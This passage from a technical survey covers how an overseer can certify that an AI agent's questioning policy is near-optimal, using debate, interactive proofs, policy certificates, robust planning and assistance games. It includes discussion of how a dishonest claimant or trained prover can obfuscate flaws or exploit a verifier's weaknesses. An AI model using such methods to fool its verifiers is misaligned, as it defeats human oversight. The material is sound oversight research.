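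If the claimant's number is too low by some amount and the challenger picks the best action, the numbers for the possible answers are too low by at least that amount on average. At least one of them must therefore be too low by at least as much, which gives the challenger a false number to pursue. In this debate, the error grew from 0.03 at the start to 0.09 at the end, so the overseer didn't need to calculate very precisely.

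Irving and colleagues use the same principle to check a claim about how many primes lie below some huge number. The claimant also states how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false, and the challenger picks that half. The two players keep halving the range until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

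### Why debate needs a capable opponent

A challenger that follows the one-step rule fails to refute the false claim of 0.75. After the first answer, it sees no benefit in a second question, so it books, with an expected payoff of 0.80. It loses because this payoff does not exceed the claimant's 0.80.

The challenger only needs to know a policy that is worth more than the claimant says is possible, even if that policy isn't optimal. It can simulate this policy after each possible answer and pursue the answer where its simulated value exceeds the claimant's number by the most. An honest claimant has a harder task, because its numbers must be high enough to withstand every challenge and low enough to pass the overseer's averaging check. It therefore needs valid upper bounds wherever the challenger might lead it.

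Irving and colleagues rest their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. An interactive proof with a single prover doesn't depend on that claim, because the overseer tests the prover with random questions instead of relying on an opponent to refute it.

### How little the overseer needs to read

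In another form of debate, called cross-examination, the claimant writes out its whole computation and the challenger points to one mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the computation is a circuit of s logic gates, the overseer needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. The first log₂ s bits identify the gate the challenger picked, and the other three give the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the total is 43 bits.

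They also prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the overseer only needs to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. No protocol can do much better, because the overseer must read at least log₂ n bits when the result depends on all n input bits. The claimant may have to write far more than the overseer reads.

An overseer could use cross-examination to check a list of upper bounds for 531,441 beliefs. The developer publishes the list, a rival system points to an entry that is too low to satisfy the required inequality, and the overseer checks only that entry. The rival needs no special insight to find such an entry, because it can check every entry in the list.

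In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that if a computation takes T steps, an honest debater can win in time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The result holds only if someone can write out the full computation in a feasible amount of space. With thirty yes-or-no questions, the written computation could have about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries.

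### Flaws that neither side can find

If the claimant gives only a summary and expands the parts the challenger disputes, a dishonest claimant can exploit the difficulty of finding the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring as an example. A claimant says that a huge number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both sides that the number isn't prime, so at least one claim must be false. Neither side can tell which without factoring the number, which may be infeasible, so the challenger will probably dispute the wrong range.

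The same could happen with query policies. If both sides had indirect evidence that a better policy existed but neither could find it, the challenger wouldn't know which action or answer to pursue.

The protocol in the 2025 paper requires less of the opponent. The claimant still divides its claim into parts, but the opponent only estimates the probability that each part is true. The claimant must then pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, the opponent can give each part a 90 percent chance of being true. The part the claimant picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the claimant hides the flaw again one level down, the estimate there is off by only 0.01. The claimant's reward depends on the size of these errors, so the claimant gains very little.

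The protocol recognises an honest claimant only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if giving every part at most a probability ε of being wrong makes the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority of studies. If two thirds of the studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a revision of July 2026 corrects the main theorem.)

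A claim of optimality is much less stable. Suppose an assistant can start with any of ten questions, and a claimant says that none of them leads to a value above v. This claim has ten parts, one for each question, and is false if any part is false. If exactly one part is false and each is equally likely to be that one, each part has only a 10 percent chance of being false, but the whole claim is certainly false. So ρ is 10, the number of parts, and the protocol is no longer more efficient than writing out the full argument. Its guarantee against false claims doesn't require stability, so an overseer who used it here would risk rejecting true claims of optimality rather than accepting false ones.

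Even for stable arguments, the guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks as 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256. The opponent's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

### Claims that depend on real answers

The claim that no policy is worth more than 0.78 when each answer is correct with probability 0.8 is purely mathematical, and an interactive proof can settle it. A claim about what is possible with actual users also depends on their answers, which can't be calculated from a formula. Complexity theorists model such a source of answers as an oracle, a black box that a computation can query but not inspect.

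IP = PSPACE does not hold for computations that consult arbitrary oracles. Its proof uses the sum-check protocol, which needs the value of a polynomial at random points. If the oracle is a user who can answer "morning" or "evening", they can't supply a value at a point such as 5,317. Debate still works because the overseer only asks the oracle real questions.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for uncertain human judgments, the claimant states how likely people are to give a certain answer. If the challenger disputes the figure, the overseer asks people and compares the share who give that answer with the claimed figure. About 2,400 answers are enough to decide with 95 percent confidence whether users answer correctly 80 or 75 percent of the time.

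The number of judgments grows with K², not directly with the length of the computation. K measures how much the probability of the final result can change when the probabilities of the answers change slightly. For a majority of three answers that are each correct with probability 0.8, K is about 1.4. If the result is right only when all of a thousand nearly certain answers are right, K is close to 1,000, and the overseer would do better to check every answer. The constants are also large. Even for K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples, because it tests the disputed probability to within 1/600.

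### A single prover and human answers

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able systems, one of which must be truthful. They look for single-prover proofs that still work when the computation consults an oracle. They start from Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's result that no efficient proof system of this kind covers every computation. For example, suppose an oracle gives 1,000 people's answers to a yes-or-no question, and the prover claims that an odd number are yes. One false answer reverses the result, so the overseer has to check nearly all the answers.

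Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting either the computation or the oracle. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. The prover first publishes a fingerprint of its full list of questions and answers, so it can't alter the list later. It then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation reaches the claimed result with these answers. The overseer checks 2/ε randomly chosen entries against the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the overseer misses them all with probability at most e⁻², about 0.14.

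Suppose a developer submits 1,000 answers from users in the flight example, 800 of them correct. That implies a reliability of 0.80 and an optimal value of 0.78. The overseer rechecks 100 random entries and finds no errors. If more than 20 of the 1,000 entries were false, the probability of finding no errors would be at most 0.13, or about 0.002 with 300 checks. With up to 20 false entries, the true reliability could be as high as 0.82 and the optimal value just under 0.80. If these records are representative of users, the overseer can use 0.80 as its upper bound on the optimal value. To confirm 0.78 exactly, it would have to recheck all 1,000 entries.

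This method is secure only against provers that can't break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. If each question can depend on earlier answers, as in a query policy, the number of checks in those versions also grows with the number of stages.

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one query is enough. The prover commits to one polynomial for the questions and another for the answers, and the overseer compares them with the oracle at a single random point. This can work for a database, which can be converted into such a polynomial, but someone the overseer trusts has to calculate the polynomial's value at that point. A person can't answer a question that corresponds to a random point, so the method doesn't apply directly to human judgment.

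### When a person does the checking

In these protocols, human judgments define what is correct and a program does the checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who checks a language model's claims and sometimes makes mistakes. It proves that more checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

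Suppose a claim consists of 20 requirements, and each check tests one of them at random. If only one requirement fails, it takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. If a human checker wrongly reports a failure in 1 percent of the checks on a true claim, that claim passes all 59 checks only 55 percent of the time. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, it passes 94 percent of the time. An overseer who relies on human checkers therefore benefits from a protocol in which each check is very likely to expose a false claim.

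Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a language model as the checker, on two sets of difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. The checker rejected most of the wrong answers that a model had been told to defend. No people took part, so these results don't show how often a human checker would make mistakes.

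### Proofs that a prediction rule is near-optimal

Interactive proofs can also reduce the data a verifier needs. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) studies how a verifier can use an untrusted learner's help to obtain a prediction rule whose error is close to the lowest in some class of rules. The verifier should need much less data than it would to learn the rule alone. This resembles certifying a query policy, because the verifier must establish that no rule in the class does much better.

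One of their protocols covers rules that use only k of n yes-or-no features. The number of random examples the verifier needs is proportional to 2ᵏ and doesn't depend on n. If five of a user's traits determine which flight they want, the verifier needs no more examples when a million traits are recorded than when a hundred are. The result assumes that all combinations of traits are equally common and that the learner can ask for the right answer for any combination. It also applies only to a single prediction, not to a sequence of questions.

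### Training provers and verifiers

Most experiments on these ideas train neural networks to play the roles. Irving and colleagues had two agents argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The agents revealed one pixel at a time to a weak classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

Results with language models are more modest. Hammond and Adam-Day report that, in a study by Kenton and colleagues, judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single model, but only slightly more accurate than judges with no help. Arnesen and colleagues found that training the debaters improved the judges' accuracy, but training a single adviser did not. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier together, and during training the prover became more accurate and the verifier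 became harder to fool.

These experiments measure average accuracy, but soundness must hold against every prover. A verifier that performs well on test problems may still accept a false claim from a prover that exploits a weakness in it. Hammond and Adam-Day show that when the prover sends only one message, training can reach a stable outcome that is not a valid proof system.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by training only the prover and keeping a fixed verifier whose soundness they can prove. An overseer could do the same with a verifier that checks claims against an explicit answer model. A poorly trained prover would then fail to prove true claims more often, but it could not make the verifier more likely to accept false ones.

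## What if the overseer does not know how reliable the answers are?

A certificate that a policy is near-optimal depends on the assumed model of how reliable the answers are. In the flight example, a policy that is provably optimal under the assumed model does worse than asking once if the user just repeats their first answer. An overseer can guard against this by collecting data or by checking the policy under several models. But the data don't cover questions that no agent has asked, and the overseer can guarantee less as it allows for more models.

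### A user who repeats the same answer

The optimal policy in the flight example asks until one answer leads by two, and its value of 0.78 depends on the answers being independent. Suppose the assistant can only ask the user, who may have misremembered a meeting and gives the same answer every time. The first answer is right with probability 0.8, and the second always matches it. The assistant asks twice, calculates a 94 percent chance of being right, and books. It is actually right only 80 percent of the time, so it earns 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Asking once earns 0.75, which is now the optimal value.

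No check within the model would expose the problem. A list of upper bounds would pass every test, and an interactive proof would confirm the value of 0.78, because both methods assume the answer model is correct.

If a share r of users repeat themselves and the rest answer independently, the policy is worth 0.78 − 0.08r. Asking once is better when r exceeds 0.375.

In this example, the overseer has more reason to worry about whether answers are independent than about whether 0.8 is the right figure for their reliability. If answers are independent, the policy stays optimal for any reliability between about 0.66 and 0.93. At a reliability of 0.7, the policy is worth 0.66 instead of 0.78, but asking once is worth only 0.65.

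### From errors in probabilities to errors in value

The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two models. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the standard version for problems with a visible state and a discount γ:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of a step, and ε_T is the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities for any one state and action. The square appears because a new error can arise at every step and each one affects all later rewards.

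With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95, ε_T = 0.1 and no error in the rewards, the bound is 19. No policy can earn more than 20, so the bound is almost useless. The bound is this loose because the accumulated error in the standard proof can exceed the total probability. The 2024 paper instead tracks how much probability can have shifted by each step. Here the two models still agree on at least 0.95ᵗ of the probability after t steps, which lowers the bound to about 9.7.

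*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves a version for hidden states and policies that use the full history. Over H steps, the error in value is at most H times the expected sum of the errors in the transition and observation probabilities along the way. If these errors total ε at each step, the bound is H²ε, so doubling the horizon quadruples it. One factor of H arises because the agent might earn a reward at every step, so an assistant that earns a single payoff at the end avoids most of it.

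Suppose the true reliability in the flight example is 0.75 instead of 0.80. Each of the two answer probabilities is then off by 0.05, for a combined error of 0.10 per question. The policy asks 2.375 questions on average, so the expected total error is about 0.24. Since total rewards span 1.15, the policy's value can change by at most half of 1.15 × 0.24, or 0.14. The actual change is 0.055.

An error in the assumed reliability can weaken a certificate of near-optimality in two ways, because the policy may be worth less than the overseer calculated and the best policy may be worth more. If correcting the error changes no policy's value by more than Δ, the gap between the two policies grows by at most 2Δ. To keep 2Δ below 0.05 with three questions, the overseer must know the reliability to within about 0.007. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 35,000 answers checked against the truth.

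Even then, the overseer would not notice the repeating user. If it measured the reliability of the first and second answers separately, it would find both right 80 percent of the time, as in the model. It would put the error at zero and wrongly conclude that the policy is worth 0.78. The lemma is still true, but the hidden state has to include everything that influences the next answer, such as what the user said before. Given the first answer, the second is right with probability 1 if the first was right and 0 if it was wrong, whereas the model uses 0.8 in both cases. The average error is 0.64, which allows a difference in value of up to 0.37, although the actual difference is 0.08.

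### Certificates from data

An overseer who doesn't trust any model can try to certify the policy from experience. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and its performance can drop sharply when it tries something new. Before each episode, the algorithm gives a range for the expected reward of its current policy and an upper bound on the policy's optimality gap. With high probability, all of these ranges and bounds are correct.

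The calculation resembles the bounds computed from a known model:

1. For each state and action, the algorithm uses its data to work out a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities.
2. It calculates the highest value that any policy could have within these ranges. This is the upper bound U, and the agent follows the policy that would achieve it.
3. It calculates the lowest value that this same policy could have within the ranges. This is the lower bound L, and U − L is the certified gap.

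An algorithm could keep its certificates true by always certifying a huge gap. Dann and colleagues therefore also limit how often the certified gap may exceed any given threshold. Older guarantees for learning algorithms limit the number of bad episodes but don't identify them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that certificates let a developer wait to deploy the policy until the certified gap falls below the tolerance.

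In another version of the algorithm, the certificate depends on background information about the person in the episode, such as a patient's medical history. The certificate can be tight for common kinds of patients and loose for unusual ones, so a human expert knows when to take over.

The method requires visible states, but an overseer can apply it to the flight example by treating each history of answers as a state. There are 15 histories, three actions and at most four steps. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of episodes needed for a certified gap of ε grows as

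SAH² / ε² + S²AH³ / ε,

apart from logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.05, this comes to about 1.2 million conversations before constants, each of which must end with someone revealing whether the booking was right. With twelve different yes-or-no questions, it comes to about 10¹⁷.

These figures are so much higher than 35,000 because the method assumes nothing about how one answer relates to another, so it would detect the repeating user. The 35,000 figure depends on the answers being independent, which the repeating user's are not.

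Testing for repetition alone takes little data, but it requires asking each user twice. If a user's two answers were independent, they would disagree 32 percent of the time, so eight conversations in a row without a disagreement would have a probability of less than 5 percent.

### Questions that nobody asked

Suppose an overseer has records of a million conversations, all with the assistant that asks once. The overseer can estimate this assistant's value very precisely, at 0.75, but can't tell whether that is optimal. The optimal value is 0.75 if users repeat themselves when asked again and 0.78 if they answer independently, and both kinds of users leave identical records when they get only one question.

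The overseer can't rule out that a second answer would always reveal the truth. The best policy would then be worth 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, so the overseer can't certify a gap below 0.15 from the records alone, however many more conversations of the same kind are added.

Someone has to try the second question to learn how reliable its answers are. The algorithm by Dann and colleagues does this automatically, because the agent follows the policy whose value could be highest, and an untested question could still be very valuable. In the flight example, each trial reduces the reward by only 0.05. Shi and colleagues proved that if actions also change the hidden state, the number of trials can grow exponentially with the horizon.

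Trials can also be unacceptable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high rewards forever, and the other leads to low rewards forever. The agent cannot tell beforehand which is which from what it observes, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside information.

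### Testing a single policy

Records of one policy are more useful if the overseer only wants to know whether that policy is good enough. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how many samples it takes to decide whether a policy's value exceeds a threshold. Actions that the policy never takes don't affect its value, so the tester can ignore them.

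The number of samples the tester needs depends on the distance to the closest model in which the verdict would be different. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly data distinguish one set of probabilities from another. If the tester accepts a probability δ of error, then in the limit of small δ the average number of samples it needs is at least about ln(1/δ) divided by the KL divergence to that closest model.

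For the assistant that asks once, the only unknown is the reliability of the answer. To confirm that the assistant's value exceeds 0.70, the tester has to distinguish a reliability of 0.80 from 0.75. The KL divergence between them is 0.0070, so at δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 430 answers. With a threshold of 0.74, the tester has to distinguish 0.80 from 0.79, which takes about 9,800 answers.

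Finding the closest model is harder when there are many states. Ariu and colleagues give an example in which a policy is worth 0.87 in one model and 0.13 in another, but −0.15 in the model halfway between them. With a threshold of zero, the policy passes in the first two models but fails in the third, so standard methods that rely on convexity don't work. They instead fix how far the probabilities may deviate from the data and look for the policy's lowest value within that limit. Their algorithm reaches the lower bound as δ shrinks. It assumes that states are visible and that the tester can sample any state and action on demand.

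Such a test can supply only the lower bound for a certificate.

### Checking a policy under several models

If the data can't show which model is right, the overseer can require the gap to be small under every model that remains plausible. The table applies this requirement to models of independent and repeated answers.

| Policy | Value if answers are independent | Value if the user repeats | Larger gap |
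|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.030 |
| Ask until a lead of two, at most three times | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.050 |
| Pick one of these at random, the longer one with probability 0.375 | 0.761 | 0.731 | 0.019 |

An overseer with a tolerance of 0.04 would accept the assistant that asks once and reject the one that was optimal under the original model. If the list of models is short, the overseer can do this check by computing one certificate per model.

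Researchers have mostly studied a different goal, finding the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) analyses problems with a finite list of models, one of which applies throughout. The models are not assigned probabilities. Assigning them would make the problem an ordinary POMDP, with the model as part of the hidden state, but a policy could then have a good average value and still do poorly in one of the models.

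The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the assistant can ask one question of either the user's colleague or the travel desk. In one model, the colleague is right 90 percent of the time and the travel desk only guesses. In the other model, their reliabilities are swapped. Always asking the same source guarantees only 0.45, and booking at once guarantees 0.50. Tossing a coin to decide whom to ask guarantees 0.65.

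Brice and colleagues prove that with n models, the agent never needs to randomise among more than n deterministic policies. They use this to show that deciding whether some policy guarantees a given reward within a limited horizon is PSPACE-complete, and so is the approximate version. So in terms of complexity class, planning for several models is no harder than planning for one. The voucher argument applies here too, so checking whether a policy has the best worst-case value is also PSPACE-complete.

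*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that uncertainty about observations alone can make some easier problems harder. Planning takes polynomial time if each state shows the agent a unique label, but the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent doesn't know which of several labellings applies. Uncertainty about how often the agent gets to see the true state also makes an otherwise NP-complete problem PSPACE-complete.

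Problems with deterministic answers remain NP-complete. Picking one of several deterministic models at random produces another deterministic model with more hidden states, so the earlier argument about small policy trees still applies. An overseer who trusts users to answer consistently, but isn't sure how they interpret the questions, faces a problem in the same complexity class as before.

Robust POMDPs replace the list of models with a continuous range of probabilities. Latha and colleagues study a version in which an adversary may pick new transition probabilities from the range at every step. They prove that it is equivalent to a two-player game in which each player may see only part of the state. With a limited horizon, an algorithm can decide whether the agent can guarantee a given reward, but the problem is PSPACE-hard. The same is true if the overseer cares about the average of the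 worst 5 percent of outcomes instead of all outcomes. Brice and colleagues note that letting the probabilities change at every step can be too pessimistic when the uncertainty concerns one fixed fact about the user.

A high worst-case value also doesn't imply a small gap. Suppose the overseer adds to the flight example a third model in which all answers are pure guesses. No policy can be worth more than 0.50 in that model, so booking immediately has the best worst-case value. If answers are in fact independent and reliable, that policy falls 0.28 short of the optimum.

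### How much error a policy can tolerate

An overseer may have no list or range of models to start from. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) take a fixed policy and a required value, and calculate how far the observation probabilities can deviate from the assumed ones before the policy might fall below that value. They allow every probability to move by up to δ. A larger δ cannot raise the worst-case value, so a program can find the largest safe δ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

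They consider two kinds of deviation:

- The deviation is fixed for each state and action, as with a badly calibrated sensor. Their algorithm then takes at most exponential time.
- The deviation can depend on the history. If the policy has a finite memory, it is enough to let the deviation depend on the state of that memory, and the calculation takes polynomial time.

Their programs handled problems with tens of thousands of states, though those programs calculate the values only approximately.

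Suppose the overseer requires a value of 0.70 in the flight example. The policy that waits for a lead of two still meets this requirement if reliability drops by up to 0.07, while asking once meets it only if the drop is at most 0.05. By this measure, waiting for a lead of two is more robust, even though it does worse with a repeating user.

Deviations that depend on the history can represent the repeating user, whose second answer is certain to be wrong if the first was wrong. But the probability of a right answer then falls from 0.8 to 0, which requires δ = 0.8. A range that wide also includes a user who is always wrong, so no policy is useful across all of it. The overseer does better to treat repetition as a separate model, as in the table above.

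### Consulting an expert when acting is too risky

Some rules for asking come with a guarantee that doesn't require the overseer to know the right model. *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to a set of possible models. For each action, the agent calculates the Bayes risk, which is the loss compared with the best action in each model, averaged across models and weighted by the models' probabilities. If every action's Bayes risk is above the penalty for consulting an expert, the agent asks the expert what to do.

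Suppose the booking assistant has heard one answer and thinks a second is equally likely to be independent of the first or a repeat of it. If the answers are independent, booking loses 0.03 compared with asking again. If the user just repeats the first answer, asking again loses 0.05 compared with booking. The Bayes risk is therefore 0.015 for booking and 0.025 for asking again. The assistant should ask an expert which to do if the loss from doing so is less than 0.015, and otherwise book.

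QMDP assumes that uncertainty about the state will disappear after the next step. The rule assumes the same about uncertainty over the model, so the agent never takes an ordinary action just to learn which model is right.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agent's value. Suppose that at each step the agent picks an action within ξ of the best one, except with probability δ. For a discount of 0.95, ξ = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and nonnegative rewards, the agent's value is at least 0.83 times (V* − 1), where V* is the optimal value. If V* is 15, the bound is about 11.6. The proof assumes that a single bad action could ruin everything that follows, so the agent's actual value should usually be much higher.

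The agent also provably consults the expert only a finite number of times, since each consultation rules out at least one model or a small region of similar models. In tests on six standard problems, the number of consultations generally fell as the agent learned, while its rewards stayed fairly steady. The agent used 50 sampled models, although the theory required more than 3,000.

All of these performance guarantees are averages over the agent's initial probabilities for the models. If the assistant gives no probability to users who repeat themselves, asking a second question is the best choice under every model it considers, so it sees no risk and consults nobody.

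### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

More recent algorithms drop the prior over models and compare the agent with a mentor, a person who can show what they would do in the current situation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that acts T times and must avoid an irreparable mistake. The goal is for two quantities to approach zero as T grows: the share of steps on which the agent asks, and the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's.

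In general this is impossible. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 kinds of situation, and advice about one kind reveals nothing about the others. In each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation, and it guesses wrong in half of them. It takes a risky action about 450,000 times and has about a 0.00001 probability of surviving, while the mentor is always safe.

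Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, and that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor's action in one situation is used in another, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two. The agent then works as follows:

1. It asks at random moments and uses the replies to learn to predict the mentor's action.
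2. Before it takes a predicted action, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action.
3. If even the most similar one is too far away, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

Learning keeps the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do. Together they bring both quantities to zero.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1, but about 530,000 for n = 10. An agent in a complicated world may therefore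 have to keep asking for a very long time before it becomes self-sufficient.

These results compare the agent with its mentor, who need not be optimal, so they do not certify near-optimality. If the mentor is a travel agent who always asks the customer once, an assistant that learns to do the same has no shortfall by this measure, but it is still 0.03 below the optimum when answers are independent. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy that an agent can approach the optimum if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result also requires a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about the world.

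Plaut and colleagues also count questions separately from rewards, because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. Their guarantee therefore doesn't establish whether any particular question was worth asking, which an overseer of a query policy wants to know. It also assumes that the mentor's policy stays the same no matter what the agent asks or how often.

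## What changes when the person answering adapts to the agent?

When the person answering can adapt to the agent, "near-optimal" can mean near the best response to how the person answers now, or near the best plan the two could follow together. The bounds and proofs described so far certify only the first, because they take the person's behaviour as given. A policy certified this way can still fall far short of the best joint plan, and in general that shortfall is even harder to bound.

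### Assistance games

An assistance game models a person and an assistant who share the same reward, although only the person knows what it is. The assistant learns about the person's objective, such as which flight they want, from what the person says and does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name in its title.

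In the original assistance game, both parties see everything except the objective. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each party may see things the other doesn't and can affect what the other sees. For example, the user may know what is in their diary while the assistant knows which flights are full.

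### Best response and best joint plan

If the person follows a fixed rule for how to reply after any history, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state contains the person's objective, the state of the world and whatever the person remembers, and each reply is an observation with known probabilities. This is true even of a person who always repeats their first answer. An assistant that maximizes expected reward in this POMDP is playing a best response to the person's rule.

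A joint plan specifies both parties' policies. Suppose the user in the flight example knows which flight they want but replies hastily, and so names the wrong one 20 percent of the time. A careful reply is always right, but the effort it takes lowers the shared reward by 0.05.

- If the user always replies in haste, the best response is to ask until one answer leads by two, at most three times. It is worth 0.78, and an overseer can certify a gap of zero.
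- If the assistant asks once and the user replies carefully, they earn 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90.

The certified policy is therefore at least 0.12 below the best joint plan. An overseer couldn't detect this gap from records of past conversations, because they contain only hasty replies.

Here the user and the assistant could improve by taking turns adapting to each other. If the user started replying carefully, the assistant would ask twice and they would earn 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80, slightly more than before. The assistant could then learn to stop after one question.

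### When neither side can improve alone

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which taking turns doesn't help. A person adds one block to a half-built structure, and then a robot adds another. The person wants either both blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each misplaced block loses 1.

Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2, and the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the first shape places their block at the side. Someone who wants the second is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of the first shape only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33, so the robot does best to put its own block on top. If the person's block is on top, the robot puts its own at the side, so it builds the second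 shape either way.

The pair would do better if a block at the side meant "first shape" and a block on top meant "second shape".

| Robot's policy | Average reward if the person acts as if alone | Average reward if the person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to someone working alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Treats each block as a signal | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The robot in the first row has a certified gap of zero if the person acts as if alone, but it earns 0.4 less than the best joint plan. Neither can fix this alone, because the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does, and if the robot starts treating blocks as signals, the reward drops to 1.2 until the person starts to signal. An overseer therefore has to decide, before looking for a certificate, whether it wants the robot to be optimal for a person who acts as if alone or wants the two to follow the best joint plan.

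### How hard joint planning is

In a decentralized POMDP, several parties each act on their own observations to earn a shared reward. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that with two or more parties and a limited horizon, deciding whether they can earn at least a given amount is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in exponential time. It contains PSPACE and is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem. Emmons and colleagues note that partially observable assistance games are equally hard.

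The problem is hard because the two parties have no shared belief to plan from. One party's best action depends on how the other will respond to observations that the first can't see. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, each party has 2³¹ policies, so there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies.

The voucher argument applies here too, so checking whether a pair of policies is optimal is coNEXP-hard. With a single-prover interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier can settle only problems in PSPACE. Such proofs therefore can't in general certify an upper bound on what the pair could achieve, unless NEXP equals PSPACE.

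Some cases are easier:

- If only the objective is hidden, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces the game to a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator, who gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible objective. With five actions and ten objectives, there are already about 9.8 million such rules. The assistant's policy that comes out of this reduction is also optimal only if the person always picks the optimal action, as *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. The method in that paper avoids listing all the rules by keeping only the person's optimal response.
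- If the two parties share all their private information, the game becomes an ordinary POMDP, as Emmons and colleagues point out.
- *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is NP-complete if the parties' observations together reveal the state and neither party affects what happens to the other or what the other observes. An assistant that asks the person questions doesn't meet the second condition.

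Even a single exchange can be hard to plan. Suppose a traveller has one of 1,000 sets of preferences and can send one of ten messages, after which the assistant books an itinerary. If each message has a fixed meaning, the assistant only needs to find the best itinerary for each one. A joint plan also has to choose the meanings, which amounts to picking ten itineraries that together suit as many kinds of traveller as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which Feige proved the 63 percent limit on fast algorithms.

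*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and learn as they go. Its polynomial-time algorithms earn at least the same fraction, 63 percent, of what the best joint plan would have earned, minus an average shortfall that shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds. Halving that shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

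### A joint plan found in one round

In the block example, the best joint plan is easy to compute. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with a person who acts as if alone and reason as follows:

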